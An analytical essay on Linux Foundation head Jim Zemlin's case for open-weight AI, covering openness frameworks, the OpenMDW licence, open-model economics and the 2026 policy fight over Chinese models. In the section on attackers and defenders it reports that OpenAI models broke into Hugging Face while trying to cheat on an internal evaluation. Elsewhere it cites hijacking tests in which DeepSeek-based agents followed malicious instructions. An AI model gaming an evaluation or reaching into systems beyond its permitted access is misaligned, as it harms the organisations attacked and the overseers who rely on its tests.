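# Jim Zemlin and the Linux Foundation on open-weight AI

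## The Linux Foundation, its leaders and what makes a model open

The Linux Foundation is a US nonprofit that gives shared software projects a legal home. Its best-known project is Linux, the operating system on most of the internet's servers. It also hosts Kubernetes, which spreads programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail, and PyTorch, a toolkit researchers use to build and train neural networks. All of this software is open source, meaning anyone may read the code, change it and pass it on. Jim Zemlin, who heads the foundation, has argued since early 2025 that AI models should be open too. He and his colleagues believe that companies which keep their models private will not keep their lead, and that no single firm should own the infrastructure AI systems share.

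### Members, money and people

The foundation is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which exist to serve their members' common interests. Its accounts fit that description. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecasts revenue of $311.3 million, including $133.3 million from memberships and donations, $83.6 million from services to projects and $58.6 million from events. Most of the rest comes from training courses. The foundation had 2,126 members, the great majority of them companies. The Linux kernel project now accounts for only $8.4 million, about 3 per cent, of the $284.8 million in forecast spending.

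Eighteen of the 23 directors come from member companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. These firms want different things from AI policy. OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service. Meta became known in AI largely for giving away its Llama models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Huawei has been under American trade restrictions since 2019. When Zemlin predicts that closed labs will lose their advantage, he is arguing against the business of companies whose employees sit on his board, so it would be a mistake to read his statements as theirs.

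Zemlin signs the annual report as executive director, but the foundation's 2026 press releases call him CEO. Nithya Ruff has chaired the board since 2019. In her letter in the annual report, she wrote that the community must develop open-source AI, meaning models, data, tools and standards together, to prevent "technological islands". Frank Nagle, an economist who studies the value of open-source software, is the foundation's advising chief economist. Mazin Gilbert heads the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025 to host shared standards for AI agents.

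The foundation can host projects, write licences and bring competitors together, and it does a fair amount of lobbying. In 2025 the board set up a committee on policy, security and AI, and the staff worked with Mozilla and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on guidance for the EU's AI Act. The staff also filed comments against proposed changes to American patent rules. But the foundation has no regulatory power and cannot make any lab, even a member, publish a model.

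The Linux Foundation has no leading AI model of its own. In his letter in the annual report, Zemlin uses the newsletter writer Ben Lorica's term "PARK stack" for the common base of AI systems: PyTorch, AI models, Ray (which distributes AI workloads over many computers) and Kubernetes. All of these except the models are Linux Foundation projects, and Zemlin conceded that there has been no "Linux" of AI models to compete with the large proprietary systems. The foundation's case for open models therefore depends on what other organisations, some of them its members, choose to release.

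### What there is to publish

Openness is fairly simple for ordinary software, because the thing to publish is the source code. A model has more parts. Its architecture is the layout of the network, written as code. Its weights are the numbers that training sets. The training code controls how the model learns, and the training data is what it learns from. The documentation describes these parts and reports test results and known limits. A developer can publish any of these parts and withhold the others.

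A closed model comes with none of the essential parts: the weights stay on the owner's computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the training code and data are public. Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard list of open-source software licences, published a definition of it in October 2024. To qualify, a system must come with the freedom to use it for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Since those freedoms mean little without the material to exercise them on, the definition also requires three things:

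- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item is a compromise. Developers must describe all their training data, including any they cannot share, and list where to get whatever is public or for sale, but they need not release the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends this by arguing that training data is not equivalent to source code, because researchers who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. That is true of most adaptation work, but it is a weaker answer for anyone who wants to audit a model, since an outsider cannot check a description against a dataset that nobody outside the company has seen. The initiative's own explainer on open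 weights goes somewhat further and expects the full dataset wherever the law allows its release. The definition may change. In November 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) opened a series of meetings on its future.

Few prominent models meet even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Full releases exist outside that group. In the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer describes a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code for a national model.

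Zemlin often writes "open source models" where the stricter term would be "open-weight". Some of his arguments hold for open-weight models too. A company can run a model on its own machines, or change suppliers when prices rise, as long as it can download the weights under a decent licence. Arguments from the history of Linux require more than weights, because Linux improved through outsiders editing the source and sending their corrections back. The Open Source Initiative argues that outsiders who have only the weights are limited to "superficial fine-tuning", meaning further training on top of the finished model. "Superficial" is unfair, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but outsiders still cannot find a fault in data they have never seen, and the original developer has no obligation to include their improvements in the next version.

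### The Model Openness Framework

The foundation has responded to the loose use of "open" with a scheme for grading models' openness. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complained of "openwashing", in which companies promoted models as open source while withholding most of the parts or attaching restrictive terms. Developers also often neglected licensing, and the paper cited a count in which 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

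Their scheme separates openness from completeness, two properties that people often conflate when they call a model "open". Openness is a yes-or-no test for each component, which passes if its licence lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. Completeness is a matter of degree and depends on how many of 17 listed components the developer has published. The current text is *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) by LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella group for AI projects. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a May 2026 presentation of the accompanying online tool, used the same three classes.

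| Class | What the developer must publish | What others can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, a model card (uses and limits) and a data card (a summary of the data) | Run, adapt and redistribute the model, and build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data and supporting tools | Study the training process and check benchmark claims |
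| I, Open Science Model | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and weights saved during training | Audit the model from end to end and reproduce a similar one |

On data, the Open Source Initiative's definition falls between the upper two classes. An Open Tooling Model needs only a data card, which is much thinner than the initiative's data information, while an Open Science Model needs the datasets themselves. (The framework is oddly relaxed about their terms, and accepts datasets under any licence or none.)

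Applying a yes-or-no rule on licences, White and colleagues counted GPT-J, a model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as open because it carries the standard Apache 2.0 software licence. They did not count BLOOM, the product of a large research collaboration, because its licence restricts certain uses. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database, treats licensing as one criterion among many and lists BLOOMZ, a later version of BLOOM, near the top. Neither verdict is wrong, because a company lawyer cares most about the restriction, while a researcher who wants to know how the model was made cares most about what its developers disclosed.

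OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a fair test case because it comes from a board member's company and many developers would readily call it open. The European Open Source AI Index describes it as open-weight, under Apache 2.0. Its architecture and final weights meet the requirements. The specification accepts Apache 2.0 for weights, although it considers the licence poorly suited to them because they are data, not software. OpenAI's published model card can double as the technical report and the record of test results, because the framework allows developers to combine documents. The data card is harder to assess because OpenAI disclosed little more than that it had trained the model on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. A lenient grader would accept that and award Class III, while a strict one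 would award no class. Neither could award Class II, because OpenAI did not publish the training code. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) likewise judged the Chinese lab DeepSeek's celebrated models "at best" open weights, because the data and crucial parts of the training process were missing.

Developers grade their own models, with or without the online tool, and the framework relies on other users to dispute false claims. White and colleagues expected the risk to a developer's reputation to deter misrepresentation. That may work for famous models, which many people inspect, but less well for little-known ones. The digital ministers of the G7 countries took a similar approach to openness in June 2026, when they published a framework that explicitly rejects a simple division into open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

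### OpenMDW

The framework was awkward to follow because code, data and documents each call for a different kind of licence. In *For Approval*, the foundation's application to have its own licence recognised by the Open Source Initiative, Dolan (2026) recalled academic researchers who wanted to adopt the framework but could not work out which licence text belonged in which part of their release. They asked for a single licence. The foundation published its licence, OpenMDW, in 2025 and version 1.1 on 28 May 2026.

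The licence is short and gives recipients permission "to deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. The materials can include architecture, weights, data, documentation and software. Anyone who redistributes them must keep the licence text and existing notices. A user who sues claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 applied that penalty only to patent suits, and Dolan describes the extension to copyright as the one substantive change.

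The most useful clause that OpenMDW adds to what the familiar MIT and Apache licences offer may be the one on outputs, which places no restrictions on anything a model produces. Some developers forbid customers to train new models on their models' outputs, a technique known as distillation, but the licensor of an OpenMDW model imposes no such ban. Standard terms also appeal to companies. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar and badly drafted model licences create legal risks that real open-source licences do not.

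OpenMDW leaves users responsible for clearing any rights that third parties may hold in the materials, so it doesn't protect them if a court finds that a model's training data infringed someone's copyright. It also covers only what the developer chooses to provide. A company can release bare weights under OpenMDW and comply fully while keeping its data and training code private. In the framework's terms, the licence can make a release open without making it complete.

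OpenMDW's largest endorsement came from NVIDIA, which sells the chips many AI models run on and so has an obvious commercial interest in models that anyone can run. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1, it said NVIDIA planned to adopt the licence for future releases in four model families: Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron. Together these cover simulation, robotics, quantum computing and AI agents. When Dolan submitted his application on 13 August 2026, he counted 19 NVIDIA models under the new version and six from the American start-up Arcee AI. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had used the earlier version for its Seed-X series.

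## DeepSeek and the claim that no lab can keep its lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download its weights. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which was sold at a much higher price, and shares in American AI companies fell sharply. Zemlin rarely posts in public, but he published two essays on the subject on 10 and 11 February. They contain most of the case he has made since that a lab can reach a new level first but cannot stay ahead for long.

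### The argument of February 2025

Zemlin (2025), in *DeepSeek Proves It*, began with the method. DeepSeek had made no large algorithmic breakthrough, he argued. It had combined known techniques in a new way, chiefly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and several rounds of fine-tuning. He compared this to Docker, a 2013 tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker rearranged features that Linux already had, and it still changed how companies run software. Competitors can copy such a rearrangement once someone has described it, and DeepSeek had published a paper on its process. (Hugging Face was trying to recreate the missing data and code.)

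Zemlin said the cost of reasoning had fallen fiftyfold, if DeepSeek's figures were right. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the independent research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate from that January that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

Some observers had accused DeepSeek of free riding on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Zemlin replied that open source works because people build on what others have done. DeepSeek had used R1 to generate examples of reasoning, fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on them, and published the improved versions. His reply is a good answer for Llama and Qwen, whose developers had released the weights for others to use. It does not address OpenAI's complaint, also from that January, that DeepSeek appeared to have violated OpenAI's terms of service by training on its models' outputs.

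Zemlin thought the real contest was between open and closed technology, and that both the United States and China would gain if open technology won. Much of the commentary treated R1 as a Chinese victory over the United States, and the politicians in Washington who later proposed to ban Chinese models also saw a contest between the two countries.

He also disagreed with the investors who sold chip makers' shares because they thought efficient models would need fewer chips. He expected people to use more AI as it became cheaper, as they had with electricity, and he pointed out that reasoning models use extra computing power on every answer. So far he has been right. In the slides for his May 2026 keynote, *Sometimes you eat the bear. Sometimes the bear eats you* (Zemlin, 2026), he put that year's capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at $700 billion, 60 per cent more than the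 year before. Spending rose even as models became cheaper, though the lower prices may not have caused the increase.

The second post took its title from a Google memo leaked in 2023, in which an engineer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors cannot copy. In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025) argued that distillation makes it very hard to keep an advance private, because outsiders can distil any system they can use. He gave two examples. Hugging Face published an open version of Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, a day after OpenAI launched it. Stanford researchers then used 1,000 worked examples and 26 minutes of training to turn an open model into a reasoning model that nearly matched o1 on mathematics, at a cost of $30 on top of the original model. Zemlin concluded that the closed labs' head start had shrunk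 to 24 hours.

Both examples are weaker than they look, because each group relied on a closed model to follow quickly. Hugging Face had copied the software around the model, and its version worked best with OpenAI's own o1. The Stanford group took its examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini.

If capabilities do spread this fast, labs cannot keep charging high prices for them. Zemlin therefore expected the value to "move up the stack", to the companies that build the most secure and convenient products on top of models.

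He had ended the first post by predicting that another lab would have a similar model, made by the same method and just as cheap, within a few weeks. The Hugging Face and Stanford projects hardly count, since one was an agent and the other taught an existing model by imitation. A better candidate is QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in early March 2025. Alibaba had trained it with reinforcement learning and reported results close to R1's from a model about a twentieth of the size. So the prediction came true, at least on Alibaba's own tests. But it was fairly safe because DeepSeek had published its method, and a closed lab that publishes nothing would be harder to match.

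### From gpt-oss to the "LLM bubble"

Zemlin made larger claims as 2025 went on. In a June interview with Tencent Technology, a Chinese news outlet, he agreed that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, would end up fully open. InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU* reports that in August he told an audience in Amsterdam that OpenAI had validated DeepSeek's direction by releasing gpt-oss, and that open models had already caught up with proprietary ones.

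OpenAI's releases that month support a less dramatic reading. It released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August and GPT-5, which it kept closed, two days later. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rates gpt-oss-120b at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150, so OpenAI was still charging for a better model than the one it gave away. Companies known for open models also keep some models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an online service. This doesn't rule out a fully open future, but these companies were not moving steadily towards one.

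By December 2025 Zemlin was more guarded. In his letter in the Linux Foundation's annual report, he conceded that AI models had no "Linux" and wrote of "a gap in state-of-the-art models". That is hard to reconcile with what he had said in August. He may have meant partly that rival companies do not maintain any one model together, as they do Linux, but he was writing about competition with "large proprietary systems", which also involves performance.

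In Tokyo the same month, he spoke of an "LLM bubble", referring to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The idea follows from the February posts. If open models are nearly as good as closed ones and much cheaper, investors who value closed labs on the expectation of years of high profits are paying too much, even if demand for AI keeps growing. The argument also requires customers to switch to open models.

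### What Nagle and Yue measured

The foundation's advising chief economist had tested both conditions a few weeks earlier in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue tracked usage and prices from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. They counted open-weight models as open. OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market for inference, the running of trained models to answer requests.

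Open models met the first condition, scoring about 90 per cent as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed score on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. By the paper's estimate, the usual delay across several benchmarks was three to six months. Closed models cost about six times as much per token. (The paper's average prices per million tokens, $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, imply a factor of eight.) Competition explains much of the difference. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and had to compete on price.

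Customers, however, had mostly stayed with closed models, which processed 80 per cent of the tokens and took about 96 per cent of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models, earned $76,000.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each closed model in use in a given week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and performed better on a benchmark. If they found one, they calculated how much less it would have cost to send all the closed model's traffic to it.

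One of their pairs was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 235B. GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen $0.18, and Qwen scored higher on both GPQA (75 per cent against 67) and a programming test (52 against 46). A company that sends GPT-4.1 a billion tokens a month would pay $2,000. Qwen would cost it $180, so the method records a saving of $1,820, or 91 per cent. If no open model had beaten GPT-4.1, the method would have recorded no saving, however cheap the alternatives were.

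Across OpenRouter, the savings were 57 to 80 per cent of spending, with a median of 70.6 per cent, depending on the benchmark and the method of choosing among several suitable open models. The calculation for the whole market starts from an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that customers spent $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025, and assumes exponential growth to reach $35.1 billion for the year. Applying the median saving to that total gives the headline figure of $24.8 billion.

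The estimate depends heavily on the growth assumption. Simply doubling the first half's spending gives a market of $17.2 billion and a saving of about $12 billion. But the paper also estimates the market from Google's token counts and from OpenAI's revenue, and both methods give larger totals, with savings of up to $48 billion. It describes the market sizes as order-of-magnitude estimates, which seems right.

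More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores, a limitation Nagle and Yue acknowledge. Closed models may be safer or give fewer made-up answers, an established supplier is easier to sue, and moving to another model costs money. If the company in the example needed two months of an engineer's time, at $15,000 a month, to rewrite and retest its prompts, it would take more than 16 months to recover the $30,000. By then both models would be out of date. Nagle made the same point to MIT's business school, where Eastwood reported in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that the $25 billion leaves out switching costs. Other reasons for staying with closed models are mistaken, such as the fear that using an open model makes a company's data public. Nagle and Yue also concede that customers could have made some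 of the savings by moving to a newer and cheaper closed model.

Nagle (2025) presented the result as "billions of dollars of possible savings" in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, a post for the foundation published the day after the paper's date. The paper offers a more cautious reading, in which the sum measures how much customers will pay for whatever benchmarks don't capture. On that reading, the results give some reason to doubt that an LLM bubble will burst. OpenRouter's customers could switch models more easily than almost anyone, and they still paid the closed labs' prices. Something kept them from switching, and if it lasts, it is a moat, even if it lies outside the model.

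### The gap in 2026

In his May 2026 slides, Zemlin said that open models reach parity in three to six months, cost about a sixth as much and perform at about 90 per cent of the frontier. He put the unrealised value at $24.8 billion. All four figures match Nagle and Yue's paper, which he dated to 2026 although its data come from the summer of 2025. He also described the gap as now "measured in weeks", although the shortest delay he gave, three months, is about 13 weeks.

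Two other items on the slide are more doubtful. Zemlin said open models had 30 per cent of "global usage", up from 1 per cent in 2024, and credited Artificial Analysis, a company best known for testing models. Nobody has a reliable count of global usage. The numbers closely resemble a December 2025 finding by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, which covered only Chinese open models in OpenRouter's traffic. The slide also lists "DeepSeek R2" among the frontier open models of 2026, but DeepSeek seems never to have released a model of that name. Epoch AI's table from that month has an updated R1 and a V3.2, and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December list V4.1 as the current line.

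The figure of 30 per cent was soon far too low for OpenRouter, where open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 26.8 to 71.7 per cent in a year, according to SnipVote's (2026) summary of the announcement *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). In the December rankings, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash together processed about 91 trillion tokens in a week, while the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, processed just under 10 trillion. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models reached 56 per cent of tokens in August on a similar routing service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company. Nagle and Yue had ended their paper by predicting that organisations would move to open models, and on these two services they did so within about a year.

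Revenue has shifted to open-weight models more slowly than usage has. According to the same summary, they now cost about a quarter as much as closed ones. If they process 71.7 per cent of the tokens at a quarter of the price, they earn roughly 39 per cent of the revenue, up from 4 per cent in 2025. The true share is probably lower, because much of the traffic goes to very cheap models like DeepSeek's.

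It is uncertain how far any of this applies outside such services. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, called all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He noted that Fireworks, a start-up that runs open models for other companies, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone, or about 280 trillion a week. The whole of OpenRouter processed 210 trillion in a week of November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's figures also leave out much closed-model use, because large customers buy directly from the labs and consumers use chatbots such as ChatGPT.

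The price advantage is also smaller among the best models. Tunguz (2026), an investor whom Zemlin cited in February 2025 on falling costs, calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was roughly 90 per cent cheaper. In August DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output, which was the first increase Mozilla had recorded in an open model's list price.

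The capability lag has not shrunk since Nagle and Yue wrote. Epoch AI has measured it repeatedly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute separately compared cyber capabilities.

| What was compared | Open models' lag | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
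| General capability | About 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | AI Security Institute, via Semafor, August 2026 |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The tests differ, so the table does not show a trend from top to bottom. But the first two rows use comparable methods, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap between them as widening slightly.

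A lag in months can also make open models sound closer than they are. It measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level open models have now, and closed labs have improved since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. Open models could stay four months behind indefinitely without ever taking the lead, and Tunguz observed that they have never held a clear one. Zemlin's claim therefore holds for individual models, whose advantage lasts a few months, but so far not for the closed labs as a group.

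Whether a few months matter depends on the customer. Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best open model was only three points behind the leading closed model on a general index. The gap was much larger for some kinds of work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent at finding several facts scattered through a very long text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41. Mozilla's survey also found that developers' projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed models. The developers blamed infrastructure costs, security and maintenance more often than the models' performance, so these practical problems are some of the reasons to stay with a closed model that were missing from Nagle and Yue's account.

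All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that closed labs have built but not released. Tech Jack Solutions noted in a summary of Epoch AI's May analysis that the real lag may therefore exceed four months. Holding a model back also protects it from distillation.

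## Concentration, security and the 2026 letter on open weights

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Zemlin had argued for a year and a half that open models would keep catching up with closed ones. Kimi K3 came close enough to alarm officials in Washington, and the foundation had to argue that the government should let Americans use such models.

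### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In some coding tests, Kimi K3 competed with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* that Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

Four days after the release, Axios (2026) reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* that parts of the administration were reviving plans to keep American companies from using Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House had considered an order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about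 stifling innovation stopped both plans, but some of them had since left. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Officials complained that Chinese models were a security risk and that their makers had stolen American technology. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The early evidence gave little reason for alarm about security. Axios (2026) reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* that British and American government testers found Kimi K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

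### The letter and its signatories

NVIDIA published the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) listed the Linux Foundation among the first 25 signatories and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. It also said that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft, one of the 25, sells access to OpenAI's models.

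OpenAI soon joined, and by 27 July Google had also signed, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The expanded version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. A closed lab could sign without committing to release its own weights, because the signatories only asked the government not to restrict open weights.

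The signatories gave three reasons to want open-weight models. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for routine work. Competition extends beyond model developers to chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can keep control of their data and whatever they build, because no supplier can lock them in. In the letter, which does not mention China, the signatories also asked for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models".

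The foundation made the same three points in its own post on 27 July, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The post is about "global AI innovation", whereas the letter is about American leadership. This global focus is closer to what Zemlin wrote about DeepSeek in 2025, and it suits an organisation with a Huawei employee on its board.

Both texts also defend distillation. The signatories placed it in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful extraction. The point matters more to the foundation than to most other signatories, because distillation was Zemlin's main reason for thinking that no lab has a moat. There is little disagreement in principle. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital, and the NSA, CISA and FBI described it as useful in a joint advisory of September 2026. In the same advisory,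 the agencies accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly through grey-market proxies.

According to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. If that reduction lasts, the labs' own defences could make open models take longer to catch up than Zemlin assumed.

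### Single points of failure

The signatories warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure. If most banks and hospitals depend on the same three services, one breach, outage or government order can affect them all at once. A bank that has downloaded a model can keep running its own copy.

Citing security concerns, the administration effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, as Forlini (2026) recalled in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Nobody could have withdrawn downloaded weights in the same way, a permanence that customers value and security officials fear.

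Open weights let a customer run a model without depending on its supplier, but the customer still inherits the model's faults. If thousands of products use the same open model, they share its weaknesses, whoever runs the copies. This is realistic, given how much of OpenRouter's December traffic went to two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In a joint report of 20 November with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A company may therefore depend on a model without knowing it.

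### Why weights are harder to secure than code

The foundation argued from its experience with software that "transparency has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". Software becomes safer when someone reads the code, finds a faulty line and corrects it, the maintainers check the correction and publish a new version, and users install it.

Weights are much harder to repair this way, because nobody can read through billions of numbers to find the ones that make a model obey a malicious instruction. Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing the model, and with the weights they can also examine its internal workings and retrain it, which users of a closed model usually cannot do. NIST, the American standards agency, tested several DeepSeek models. *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that agents running on the most secure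 of them were 12 times more likely than American reference models to follow malicious instructions in hijacking tests. In a separate test, a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

After such a weakness is found, DeepSeek can train a safer successor, but it cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. Old versions of ordinary software stay in use too, but a company whose web server has a known hole has good reason to upgrade because it is the likely victim, while an attacker benefits from keeping a model that answers nearly every malicious request.

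The letter's signatories conceded part of this, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The foundation repeated the admission almost word for word. Neither text addresses how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. The House committees put the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing.

The comparison with open-source software works better for the programs around a model than for the model itself. An AI agent needs a "harness", software that shows the model its surroundings and carries out its actions. Harnesses are code, so people can read and patch them, and the foundation is right that they shape what an agent does. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 30 organisations, also works on them. The foundation joined as a founding member on 27 July, and NVIDIA contributed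 NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit. In his statement Zemlin said that open source had become "the backbone of modern computing" because everyone could see, improve and secure it, and that AI deserved the same. He called the group "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance", which is a little awkward because the foundation presents itself as neutral ground between competitors.

A secure harness protects the people who use it. Attackers can take the same weights and write a harness of their own.

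### Attackers, defenders and Hugging Face

The main reply to all this, in both the letter and the post, is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. The foundation's example was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to the foundation, the company's defenders could not respond with closed models, and could analyse the attack and repair the damage only because they had open ones.

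Forlini reported that the attackers were OpenAI models, which had broken in while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. So a closed lab had lost control of its models, and open models helped deal with the consequences. This is good evidence for the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of every model. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would work on the problem immediately. A closed lab could offer such a model to defenders it has checked in advance, and Zemlin's May 2026 slides name two schemes of this kind. Their weakness is that the lab decides who counts as a defender, and a small company may not have been approved before it is attacked.

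Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the general claim in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, customers' control and, "at least for some use cases", competition. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where he feared a capable model might help someone create a pandemic quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

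The biological example is better than a cyber one would have been, because software defenders can ship a patch in days. It does not show that today's open models are dangerous in this way. Amodei did not claim that they are, and he wanted tests to settle the question.

He thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, because the people he worried about were not law-abiding American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, which it could do without publishing them. He proposed instead to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

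Compulsory testing is effective only if models that fail stay unreleased, so Amodei's plan could block particular open-weight models even though it does not ban them as a category. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That may be reasonable for a closed model, which its owner can withdraw when harm appears, but open weights can't be recalled once they are published. Amodei has the better argument here, but his plan needs China's cooperation, a large practical problem that he partly acknowledges. Without that cooperation, Moonshot could skip the tests and publish anyway. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons was possible because China has reason to fear them too.

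### Project Glasswing

Three months before the letter, the foundation joined a security project that depends on a closed model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it had judged too dangerous for general release, to find and fix flaws in important software. Zemlin told his May audience that more than 50 organisations had access, with $100 million in usage credits, and that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had survived 27 years of audits. In its April newsletter (Linux Foundation, 2026), the foundation called the project "landmark" and promised defenders a durable advantage.

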